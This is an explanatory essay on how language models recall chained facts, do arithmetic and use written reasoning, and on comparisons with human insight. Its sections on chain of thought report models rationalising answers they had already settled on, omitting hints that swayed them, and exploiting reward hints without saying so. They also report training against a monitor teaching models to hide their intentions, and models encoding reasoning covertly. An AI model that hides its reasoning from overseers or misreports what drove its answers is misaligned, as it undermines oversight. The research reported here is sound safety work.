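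| Second linking entity | 5.6 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Third linking entity | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Final answer | 4.6 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer becomes readable at the end of the question at about layer 4, before the first linking entity is readable anywhere. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The GPT-J figures are weaker evidence for it. At the end of the question, the answer appears before all the linking entities, but this is about four layers after the first linking entity appears at the subject, so a chain of steps could have started there before the answer appeared.

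In two-fact questions, the linking entity appeared before the answer on average. In Llama 3, it appeared at the subject at about layer 4.6, and the answer appeared at the end at about layer 10. But the order varied between questions. Among those where both were readable in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37 per cent of two-fact cases, 46 per cent of three-fact cases and 70 per cent of four-fact cases.

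Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a recall-and-extract framework. The MLP parts of early layers recall many entities that might be relevant, each with some probability. They do this at the subject, where the first links come up, and also at the end of the question, where the model has read all the wording. Attention in later layers then extracts the entities that bear on the answer. The probability of an answer $e_n$ is a sum over possible routes $\pi$:

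$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x).$$

Suppose the chain has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer with probability 0.9, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and gives it with probability 0.4. The model's overall probability of giving the right answer is then 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. On this view, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model used the chain or direct recall, because both contributed.

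The framework fits what Liu and colleagues found, but it would also fit the opposite result. If the linking entities come first, we can attribute this to the chain being the dominant route, and if the answer comes first, to direct recall being dominant. The framework would be much easier to test if someone could measure the weights of the routes independently. Liu and colleagues accept that part of their interpretation is still a hypothesis.

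The readings are also uncertain. Descriptions from early layers are noisy, and common names, such as those of countries, can appear in them by chance. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90 per cent of descriptions least similar to the question, the inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. Failing to find an entity is also weak evidence that it is absent. Claude keeps track of the length of a line without any number appearing in the Jacobian lens, so a linking entity could be present in Llama 3 before it appears in the descriptions.

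Even a reliable reading would not show that the model uses what it has recalled. If a question ends by asking for a language, the wording alone makes a few common languages likely answers, and one of them may be right by chance. Restricting the analysis to correctly answered questions increases the share of these lucky guesses, because it removes the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found that later entities were less often readable on questions the models got wrong, and took this to mean that weak recall causes errors. But we'd also expect this pattern if some answers are easier to guess.

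To find out whether the early answer matters, researchers damaged the activity at one position and layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damage to early layers near the end of the question did more harm than damage at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3, damage near the end did much less harm than damage at the subject, so the early signal matters least in the model where the inversion is clearest. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" are much better evidence about how a model reaches its answer, because they produced the specific answer that the new linking entity required.

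### How models add

Arithmetic makes it easier to test whether a model adds up cues, because researchers can run every problem in a range and see when each unit is active. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four public models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from about the middle of the network onward compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent of the units in each of these layers, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

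Most of these units follow simple rules. For example, one is active in subtraction problems when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, or on the range that one of the two numbers falls in. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one such rule, and called the collection a bag of heuristics.

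A simplified version shows how weak rules can give an exact answer. Suppose one unit adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. If we delete the first unit, 158 ties with 148.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units that followed one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. They then switched off, for each problem, units whose rules should apply to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other units. These results are what we'd expect if many units each add to the answer.

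Llama 3's mistakes also fit this explanation. The problems it got wrong had slightly more applicable units than those it got right, but the units together gave less support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither run a robust algorithm nor recall memorised sums. They point out that people defined the rules, so the labels may reflect human categories. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that processes one digit at a time may work differently.

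Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum 36 + 59. Their attribution graph has parallel paths. One estimates the rough size, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a result ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

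The researchers separated the two paths by suppressing individual features. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum, so it is not a memorised sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict 1995 as the year of publication (1959 + 36, where 1959 is the starting year implied by the journal's founding date). Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

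When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a good justification, since the method does give 95, but the graph contains no sign of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from the explanations in its training texts, and learned to add by a separate process.

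### One procedure or many rules

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models have an algorithm for addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and circles together form a kind of helix.

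On a circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Turning by both amounts gives 15, which is position 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at position 95. The line separates 95 from 195, and the smaller circles presumably help when the larger one is imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

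They tested the representation by replacing the model's activity for a number with the helix they had fitted to it. The real activity raised the score of the right answer by 8.3 and the helix raised it by 7.2, so the helix keeps most of what the model uses for addition. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, a generic summary of the same size kept more than the helix did. The detailed account of the steps covers only GPT-J. For the other two models, the main evidence is that they also form a helix for the sum.

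Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement can't come from a difference between models. Some of it comes from describing the models at different levels, since a unit that is active for sums ending in 5 could be one of the parts that read a position on a circle. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also reports a division in which MLP layers mainly compute the answer's rough size and attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is even. But some features in Claude respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which the circles don't capture well.

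GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, but its mistakes don't settle whether it uses an algorithm, because a network that carried out the Clock algorithm imprecisely would also make mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues contrast such failures with the reliability of a real algorithm. A better test would be to predict from each account which sums a model gets wrong.

### Whether a sum of cues is a derivation

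There is a good case that a sum of cues is not a derivation. In a derivation, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and the cues don't guarantee the answer in this way. In the bag of heuristics, most of the units that favour 158 also favour many other numbers, and 158 is the output because it has the highest total. An explanation must also leave out what makes no difference. If there are enough cues, removing any one of them may not change the answer, so it seems that none of them belongs in the explanation.

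We can apply the requirement to groups of cues, which weakens the objection about redundancy. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 well-chosen units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The point about premises is harder to answer, but several cues together can sometimes entail an answer that none entails alone. For example, a number that is within 4 of 92 and ends in 5 must be 95, and Claude computes something close to both premises.

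The cues in a sum also depend on one another more than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Circuit Tracing* explains why a single layer of units can't detect that two numbers add up to 5. Suppose a unit is active when a weighted sum of signals from the two numbers is above 0, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. These two problems together contain the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit's total input is the same for both pairs of problems. The unit must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. To avoid this error, the network has to detect particular combinations of numbers first and combine the results later, which is a short series of steps.

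We can therefore call Claude's route to 95 a derivation in the sense of a process, though it differs from the method taught in school. The deduction from "near 92" and "ends in 5" is tidier than what the network does, because the network's cues are graded and sometimes fail to respond when they should. By contrast, the cues behind the shortcut to "United States" would favour the same country whatever year Johansson was born in, so they explain why the model gave the answer but provide no reason to think it is right. A sum of cues is a derivation only if the cues track the properties that make the answer correct.

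Cues can add up to an intermediate result even when none of them is conclusive. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms together activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the description didn't mention. These led to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. The answer therefore depended on the intermediate result. A doctor also weighs symptoms that prove nothing individually, and few people would deny that the diagnosis has a derivation.

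### Why sums and facts may differ

Cues work well for arithmetic because a rule about last digits holds for every sum, so a model can learn it from some sums and apply it to others. The model can also work out the rough size and the last digit of the answer at the same time, because both depend only on the numbers in the question.

Most facts are not regular in this way. Nothing about the name Hay suggests a birthplace of Showing, so the only cues to an invented birthplace are associations from training texts. If Russ and Showing never appear together in those texts, a model has to find Hay first or fail, and the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on separate facts did fail. This also helps explain why removing shortcuts lowered scores so much in Yang and colleagues' tests. Questions that chain four real facts are probably somewhere in between, because their wording often limits the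 possible answers.

Arithmetic also needs a chain when one operation depends on the result of another, as in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where Claude's intermediate results appeared in order. But Pan and colleagues report that Lin and others found models that ignored the order of operations even when it mattered. These models did well on problems with a fixed layout, but their accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the statements. A model could also use both methods on a single problem, adding up cues to get each result and passing it to later layers for the next operation.

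## Written reasoning and the process behind the answer

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it had already given the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. The text may be the process itself, with each line producing the next, a partial record that omits some of what decided the answer, or a justification for an answer the network had already reached. All three occur, and which one occurs depends largely on whether the model could have answered without writing anything.

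### Why writing steps adds computing power

A forward pass goes through the layers only once, which limits how many of its steps can depend on one another. Suppose five people, A to E, sit in a row, and each move shifts three neighbours round by one place. Shifting the first three turns ABCDE into CABDE, and shifting the last three then gives CAEBD. The same moves in the opposite order give EABCD, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to work out the final order.

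A model that writes down the arrangement after every move needs only the latest arrangement and the next move to produce each line, however many moves there are. A model that has to answer at once can save layers by combining neighbouring moves in parallel pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth. If each layer halves the number of moves, 16 moves become 8, 4, 2 and then 1 over four layers, so a network with two layers would still have four moves left to combine.

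In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a general version of this problem, in which a move can be any of the 60 rearrangements that such shifts can produce. Without written steps, networks with two layers could follow about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. A layer can therefore handle more than one move, but every network had a limit. Four-layer networks that wrote out each arrangement were always right on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60. Here the written text is the process that produces the answer, and it also justifies the answer well, because anyone can check each line against the one before it.

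Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's computing power grows with the number of steps it writes. For an input of length $n$, a number of steps that grows only with $\log n$ adds little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The seating problem is an automaton with 60 states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume a somewhat idealised transformer, and the claim that a single pass cannot simulate every automaton relies on an unproved conjecture that most specialists believe.

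The same limit applies to arithmetic. Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that, under the same conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. A five-layer transformer can do it by performing one operation at a time and copying out the rest of the expression, as in (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) = 5 × (7 − 4) = 5 × 3 = 15. The longer the text it writes, the more operations it can perform in sequence, each depending on earlier results.

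These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, so they don't show that any particular question is too hard for a large model. He and colleagues also gave the rearrangement problem, described in words, to Qwen3-32B, a public model. With four moves, it was right 62 per cent of the time when it could reason in writing and at most 3 per cent of the time when filler replaced its reasoning. A four-layer network can learn to follow 30 moves, so the much deeper Qwen3-32B probably failed on four without written reasoning more because of what it learned in training than because of its number of layers.

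### Cutting and corrupting the written steps

Researchers test whether a model uses its written steps on a particular question by changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and others cut Claude's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

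Different tests of whether a model relies on its written reasoning can give opposite results on the same task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four kinds of yes-or-no question, one of which asks whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that led to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The models didn't need the text to answer these questions, but they followed it when it was wrong. If an answer changes after someone corrupts the text, this shows that the text influences the answer, but not that the model needed it.

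A model may also use very little of its written reasoning. Experiments by He and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, but shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A model can still answer correctly after shuffling if it only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Given only the first half of its chain on one of the sets, Qwen3-32B got 33 per cent of the problems right, and that half already contained the answer for 38 per cent.

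*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) also finds that, in corruption tests, models given a finished chain tend to copy the answer stated in it instead of following the steps. To learn whether a model has an answer before it finishes writing, researchers have to stop it partway. In the models studied, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that ended up right were already right after the first step, so the early steps were not written around an answer the model already had.

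### Answers fixed before the text

Researchers also look for the answer in the network's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from that activity. Cox and colleagues applied one at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its reasoning. They judged it by the chance that it would give a higher "yes" score to a random case that ended in "yes" than to one that ended in "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached at least 0.98 in every model on anachronisms and on judgments about social behaviour. It reached between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task on which writing out the reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, rose from 65 to 90 per cent on that task.

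They then pushed the model's activity along the probe's direction to see whether the answer would flip. It often did, much more often than after an equally large push in a random direction. In one case the model reversed its answer on whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, and justified the new answer by stating that he is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar effect on reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often rationalised the change.

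These experiments are good evidence that a model can have a leading answer before it writes and can invent reasons for it, but weaker evidence that the written reasons don't affect the answer. Cox and colleagues intervened at every token the model wrote, so the intervention may have changed the answer partly by changing the text.

The same pattern appears in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with three methods. The first was a probe. The second stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer. In the third, a separate language model read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the text had reached. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the separate model could identify the answer from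 the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved as the reasoning went on. A gap near 0 means they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal answer even on hard questions.

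They call such text performative, but text that follows an early answer isn't necessarily a performance. People often guess the answer to a problem and then check it, and the check is useful if it could have changed their minds. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, come closer to testing this. They forced three public reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only the cases in which reasoning made the model much more confident, so the results don't show how often reasoning matters.

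In these cases the confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens for Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on to question or recheck the answer, but this rarely affected it. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the text before the jump, 61 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's answers stayed the same, compared with 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it.

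The text before the jump therefore seems to be part of the process, while the text after it mostly does not. However, the decisive sentence may sometimes be the one where the model first writes down its answer. Altering the numbers before the jump could then change the final answer simply by changing the number the model copies. The test would be more convincing if it altered only the steps that led to the written answer.

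A probe that appears to detect a model's decision can also be detecting only the next word, because a model's activity just before it writes a name must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied texts in which a model mentions a wrong candidate before it first names the right one. At the token just before the wrong name, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent by chance. The second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, barely above its chance level of 19 per cent. The final answer could not be read sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but could be read 86 per cent of the time one token before.

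Han and colleagues used a different model, a different probe and exam questions, and found the opposite. The final answer was much easier to read than the next name, which supports the claim that answers to recall questions settle early. Cox and colleagues' probe also avoids the problem, since it reads the activity where the next word begins an explanation rather than an answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that choose between acting and abstaining. For at least the first three-quarters of the reasoning, its probe did no better than one given only the text. It became almost perfect only at the end, so some decisions do form while the model writes.

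### Influences the text leaves out

Written reasoning may leave out part of what determined an answer, even when it helped produce that answer. In 2023, Turpin and others added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young, the cues regularly swayed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their written reasoning.

Researchers now turn this into a score. In the version described in *CRoS* (2026), they take questions the model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that answer, the score is the share in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 40 of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 texts acknowledge the hint, the score is 25 per cent. Open-ended questions make it unlikely that the model would reach the hinted answer by luck.

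In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic applied a test of this kind to two reasoning models, using six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint's influence 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hint's influence were longer than those that included it, so length does not indicate completeness. In a related experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints that earned them rewards, and they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

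Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend on how the texts are judged. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but this may be ordinary summarising, since a short answer leaves out much of the reasoning.

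The hint test is useful because the researchers planted the hint and know that it affected the answer, so they can check whether the text omits it. Neither passing nor failing shows whether the other steps in the text are real. For example, a model that fails may have reached two answers by real steps and used the hint to choose between them, and the text may record those steps and omit only the hint.

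### Computation over meaningless tokens

The gap between text and process is widest when the text contains no reasoning. Lanham and others found in 2023 that replacing a chain of thought with dots gave models no benefit, but some later models do benefit from such filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer, and tested two large public models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, the filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent. On questions asking for the sum of two facts, it rose only from 21 to 24 per cent.

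Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's activity at each dot. If the question is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the intermediate results are 74 and 6 and the answer is 80. On such questions, DeepSeek V3 usually represented the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the two facts but failed to add them.

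To test whether the model used what it computed at the dots, they paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced what it stored at the dots with what it had stored there for the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. The model gave that answer only 13 per cent of the time, probably because it could still read the original question directly. In questions that add two facts, replacing only what was stored at the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 per cent of the full effect. The other 41 positions had little influence.

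They also showed that an outsider could recover the hidden steps without knowing what to look for. They collected the words that the logit lens found at the dots, removed those common to all questions, and gave the top 50 to another language model, which did not see the question. Its best two guesses included the right intermediate results in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. For the sums of two facts, much of this accuracy depended on context, such as the names of elements on the list. But in the equations, which had no such context, the right number was among the top two words 82 per cent of the time, even without the second model.

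Filler adds width to a model's computation, as He and colleagues point out, but doesn't extend its depth as written steps do. The dots give the model more positions at which to compute, but their content is fixed in advance, so a result that the top layers reach at one dot can't go back to the bottom layers at the next. Brauer and colleagues' readings fit this explanation. With dots, the intermediate results of the equations appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without them, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each result became readable just before the model wrote it.

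Ordinary sentences also give a model extra positions for computation, so it may do better after writing a chain of thought without using what the text means. Better answers alone therefore don't show that the text describes the process behind them. Comparing the text with an equal length of filler, as He and colleagues do, helps to separate the effect of its meaning from that of the extra positions. Brauer and colleagues' results suggest also examining activity at the tokens, which can reveal steps that the words don't. But they chose tasks with intermediate results that are easy to name, and the models were not concealing their steps. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of closed models don't share.

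### Steps a model cannot do without

A common reply to these findings is that they mostly concern questions a model could answer without writing. Emmons and others argued in 2025 that when a task does require written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a reader. The premise has good support. A proof by He and colleagues shows that on tasks that need enough serial steps, any accuracy above what a single pass can reach depends on the content of the chain, however the model was trained. The gap that Boppana and colleagues measured almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions, and Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on the task where writing helped most.

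A model may not use the words in its chain of thought with their ordinary meaning, even when it can't do without the chain. The theorems require the chain to carry information but, as He and colleagues acknowledge, they don't require it to be readable or faithful. A model could in principle encode an intermediate result in the word choice of a harmless sentence. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in this way.

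The evidence that models usually rely on the ordinary meaning is more indirect. When Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers before the decisive sentence by 5 or less, many answers changed, as expected if the model calculates with the numbers it has written. For their small networks, He and colleagues chose the format of the chain, so the meaning of each written arrangement was known. In large models, a stricter test, like the swap of "spider" for "ant", would replace one written result with another and check whether the answer changes to the value that follows from the replacement.

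Training also affects how readable a model's written reasoning remains. Baker and others, cited by Brauer and colleagues, found that strong training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions in text the monitor accepts. In a joint paper in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described the chance to monitor models through their written reasoning as new and fragile, and called on developers to preserve it.

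## Insight in people and sudden turns in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes stop partway through their written reasoning, reject what they have written and try again. Researchers have compared these passages to human insight, but psychologists use the word for a fairly specific experience, in which a person gets stuck on a problem, comes to see it differently, and then suddenly reaches the solution and feels sure that it is right.

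### Getting stuck and seeing a problem differently

The best-known early example comes from Wolfgang Köhler's studies of chimpanzees in the 1910s. Some of the chimpanzees could not reach a banana by jumping, and eventually stacked boxes under it and climbed up. Köhler thought they had come to see the boxes as a way to reach the fruit, and had not just found the solution by trial and error.

Karl Duncker found something similar in people. In the usual version of his candle problem, people have to fix a candle to a wall using some matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this harder when the box is full of tacks than when it is empty, presumably because a full box looks like a container rather than a possible shelf.

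Stellan Ohlsson developed this idea into a theory of representational change. On his account, people get stuck because the way they first represent a problem rules out the solution. They escape by changing the representation, for example by putting an object in a new category or dropping a restriction they had imposed on themselves. In the nine-dot problem, people must draw four connected straight lines through nine dots arranged in a square. Most keep their lines inside the square, although the instructions don't require it and the solution needs lines that run outside.

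These accounts rest on what researchers infer from behaviour. Janet Metcalfe wanted a measure she could take while people were still working. *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* describes how she asked them to write down a number from 0 to 10 every ten seconds, where 0 meant "cold", or far from the solution, and 10 meant they were certain they had it. In 1987 she and David Wiebe compared insight problems with problems that people solve in several steps, such as algebra. These warmth ratings rose gradually before people solved the multi-step problems, but tended to go straight from cold to solved on the insight problems.

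A warmth rating records how close people think they are to a solution, which may differ from how close they actually are. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (2018) describes two models of what happens before the solution. In the continuous model, an unconscious search through memory gradually approaches the solution, and insight comes when the solution becomes conscious. In the discontinuous model, misleading early hunches bring people to an impasse, which they escape only by seeing the problem in a new way. If the discontinuous model is right, warmth should rise with each false lead and fall when the person gives it up, then surge at the end.

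Later results are mixed. One study found that warmth, the feeling of being close to a solution, rose more abruptly for riddles that people solved with an "aha" experience than for those they solved without one. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, asked 51 people to work out the magic tricks in 32 short videos. Warmth ratings did not differ between the tricks that people said they had solved by insight and the others.

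### Whether insight is ordinary problem solving

Robert Weisberg has long argued that insight needs no special process beyond memory, search and reasoning. In 1981 he and Joseph Alba told people working on the nine-dot problem that they had to draw outside the square. Most still failed, so dropping the assumption that the lines must stay inside the square isn't enough to solve the problem.

In 2001, James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle suggested that people choose whichever move seems to make the most progress, and look for another approach only when they notice that progress is too slow. In the nine-dot problem, someone who stays inside the square can cross out three dots with the first line and two with each of the next two. This leaves six dots for three lines, then four for two, then two for one, so the remaining lines always need to cover an average of two dots each.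 People get little warning that their approach is wrong until the last line, when no line from their current position crosses both remaining dots.

According to this explanation, insight is ordinary search guided by a misleading measure of progress. People still eventually abandon one approach for another, so the dispute is mostly about what causes the change. Evidence that a model has changed its approach would therefore not show that it used a special process.

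Insight also seems to be a fairly good sign that a solution is right. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) reports that Salvi and others found solutions that came with sudden insight more likely to be right than those people worked out in steps. Hedne and colleagues found the same with magic tricks, and their participants were also more confident in their insights. One possible reason is that someone working in steps can offer a partial result as a guess, while someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer until it comes.

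But people can also have the feeling of insight about a wrong solution, which psychologists call a false insight. As Webb and colleagues point out, Metcalfe found that people often gave a plausible but wrong answer with a high warmth rating. Webb and colleagues suspected that the two findings differed because researchers had used different tasks, or had asked people whether they had an insight instead of how strongly they felt one. In three experiments with many kinds of problem, they had people rate their "aha" experience, confidence, surprise, pleasure and sense of impasse on continuous scales. Continuous ratings fit the evidence better than sorting problems into two types, since one person may solve a trick problem by insight while another works it out.

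### What researchers can measure in a model

Four criteria for insight recur in this work: impasse, suddenness, restructuring and felt certainty. Researchers can look for a counterpart to each in a model, but some counterparts match better than others.

| Criterion | Evidence in people | Possible evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse | No progress, with low warmth ratings | The right answer stays improbable as the reasoning goes on |
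| Suddenness | Warmth jumps just before the solution | The probability of the final answer jumps between one sentence and the next |
| Restructuring | The person uses or describes part of the problem in a new way | The model starts to use different intermediate results, and changing them changes the answer |
| Felt certainty | Confidence ratings | A high probability for the answer, which is not evidence of a feeling |

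Scalena and colleagues forced a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. Confidence measured this way differs from a warmth rating, because it depends on whether the model can already give the answer. Someone halfway through an algebra problem may have no idea of the answer but still know that half the work is done, and so give a fairly high warmth rating. A model forced to answer at the same point can only guess. Its confidence may stay low until the last line of a routine calculation and then jump, so the jump alone isn't evidence of insight. A measure of how much of the work the model has completed would be closer to a warmth rating.

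Restructuring is the most important criterion and the hardest to test. A model can write that it is trying a new approach while continuing with the old one, or change its approach without mentioning it. Tests like the swap of "spider" for "ant" could show which intermediate results a model uses before and after a supposed insight, but studies of sudden turns in reasoning have mostly relied on the text the model writes.

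### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

The comparison became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The company rewarded correct answers and gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, the model interrupted its solution to an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment", then wrote that it would re-evaluate its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink a problem.

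The published excerpt is weak evidence of restructuring. After the announcement, the model returns to the original equation and squares both sides, just as it did the first time. Checking one's work doesn't require seeing the problem differently.

Attempts to reproduce the result also suggest that a model's reflective phrases and its self-correction can occur separately. According to Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, Zichen Liu and others found that models already wrote self-reflection at the start of such training, so the training can't have created the habit. In *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu's group doubted that the reflection was more than superficial. Xie and others trained a model that corrected itself in complex ways but never used phrases like those in DeepSeek's example.

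Yang and colleagues then compared four smaller models trained on R1's outputs with four ordinary models from the same families. One type of puzzle was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 90 from 2, 26 and 38 (2 × 26 + 38). The R1-trained models more often began sentences with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and tended to use "I" rather than "we". Yang and colleagues think the use of "I" suggests greater self-awareness, but a model trained on R1's outputs would pick up R1's vocabulary even without self-awareness.

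They also measured how probable each sentence was according to the model that wrote it. Self-reflective sentences tended to be less probable than the rest, which links such language to uncertainty. On the number puzzles, the R1-type models became less certain as the problems got harder. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, they became more certain, perhaps because they kept repeating the puzzle's statements. An average over sentences therefore reflects both confidence in an answer and how easy the text is to copy.

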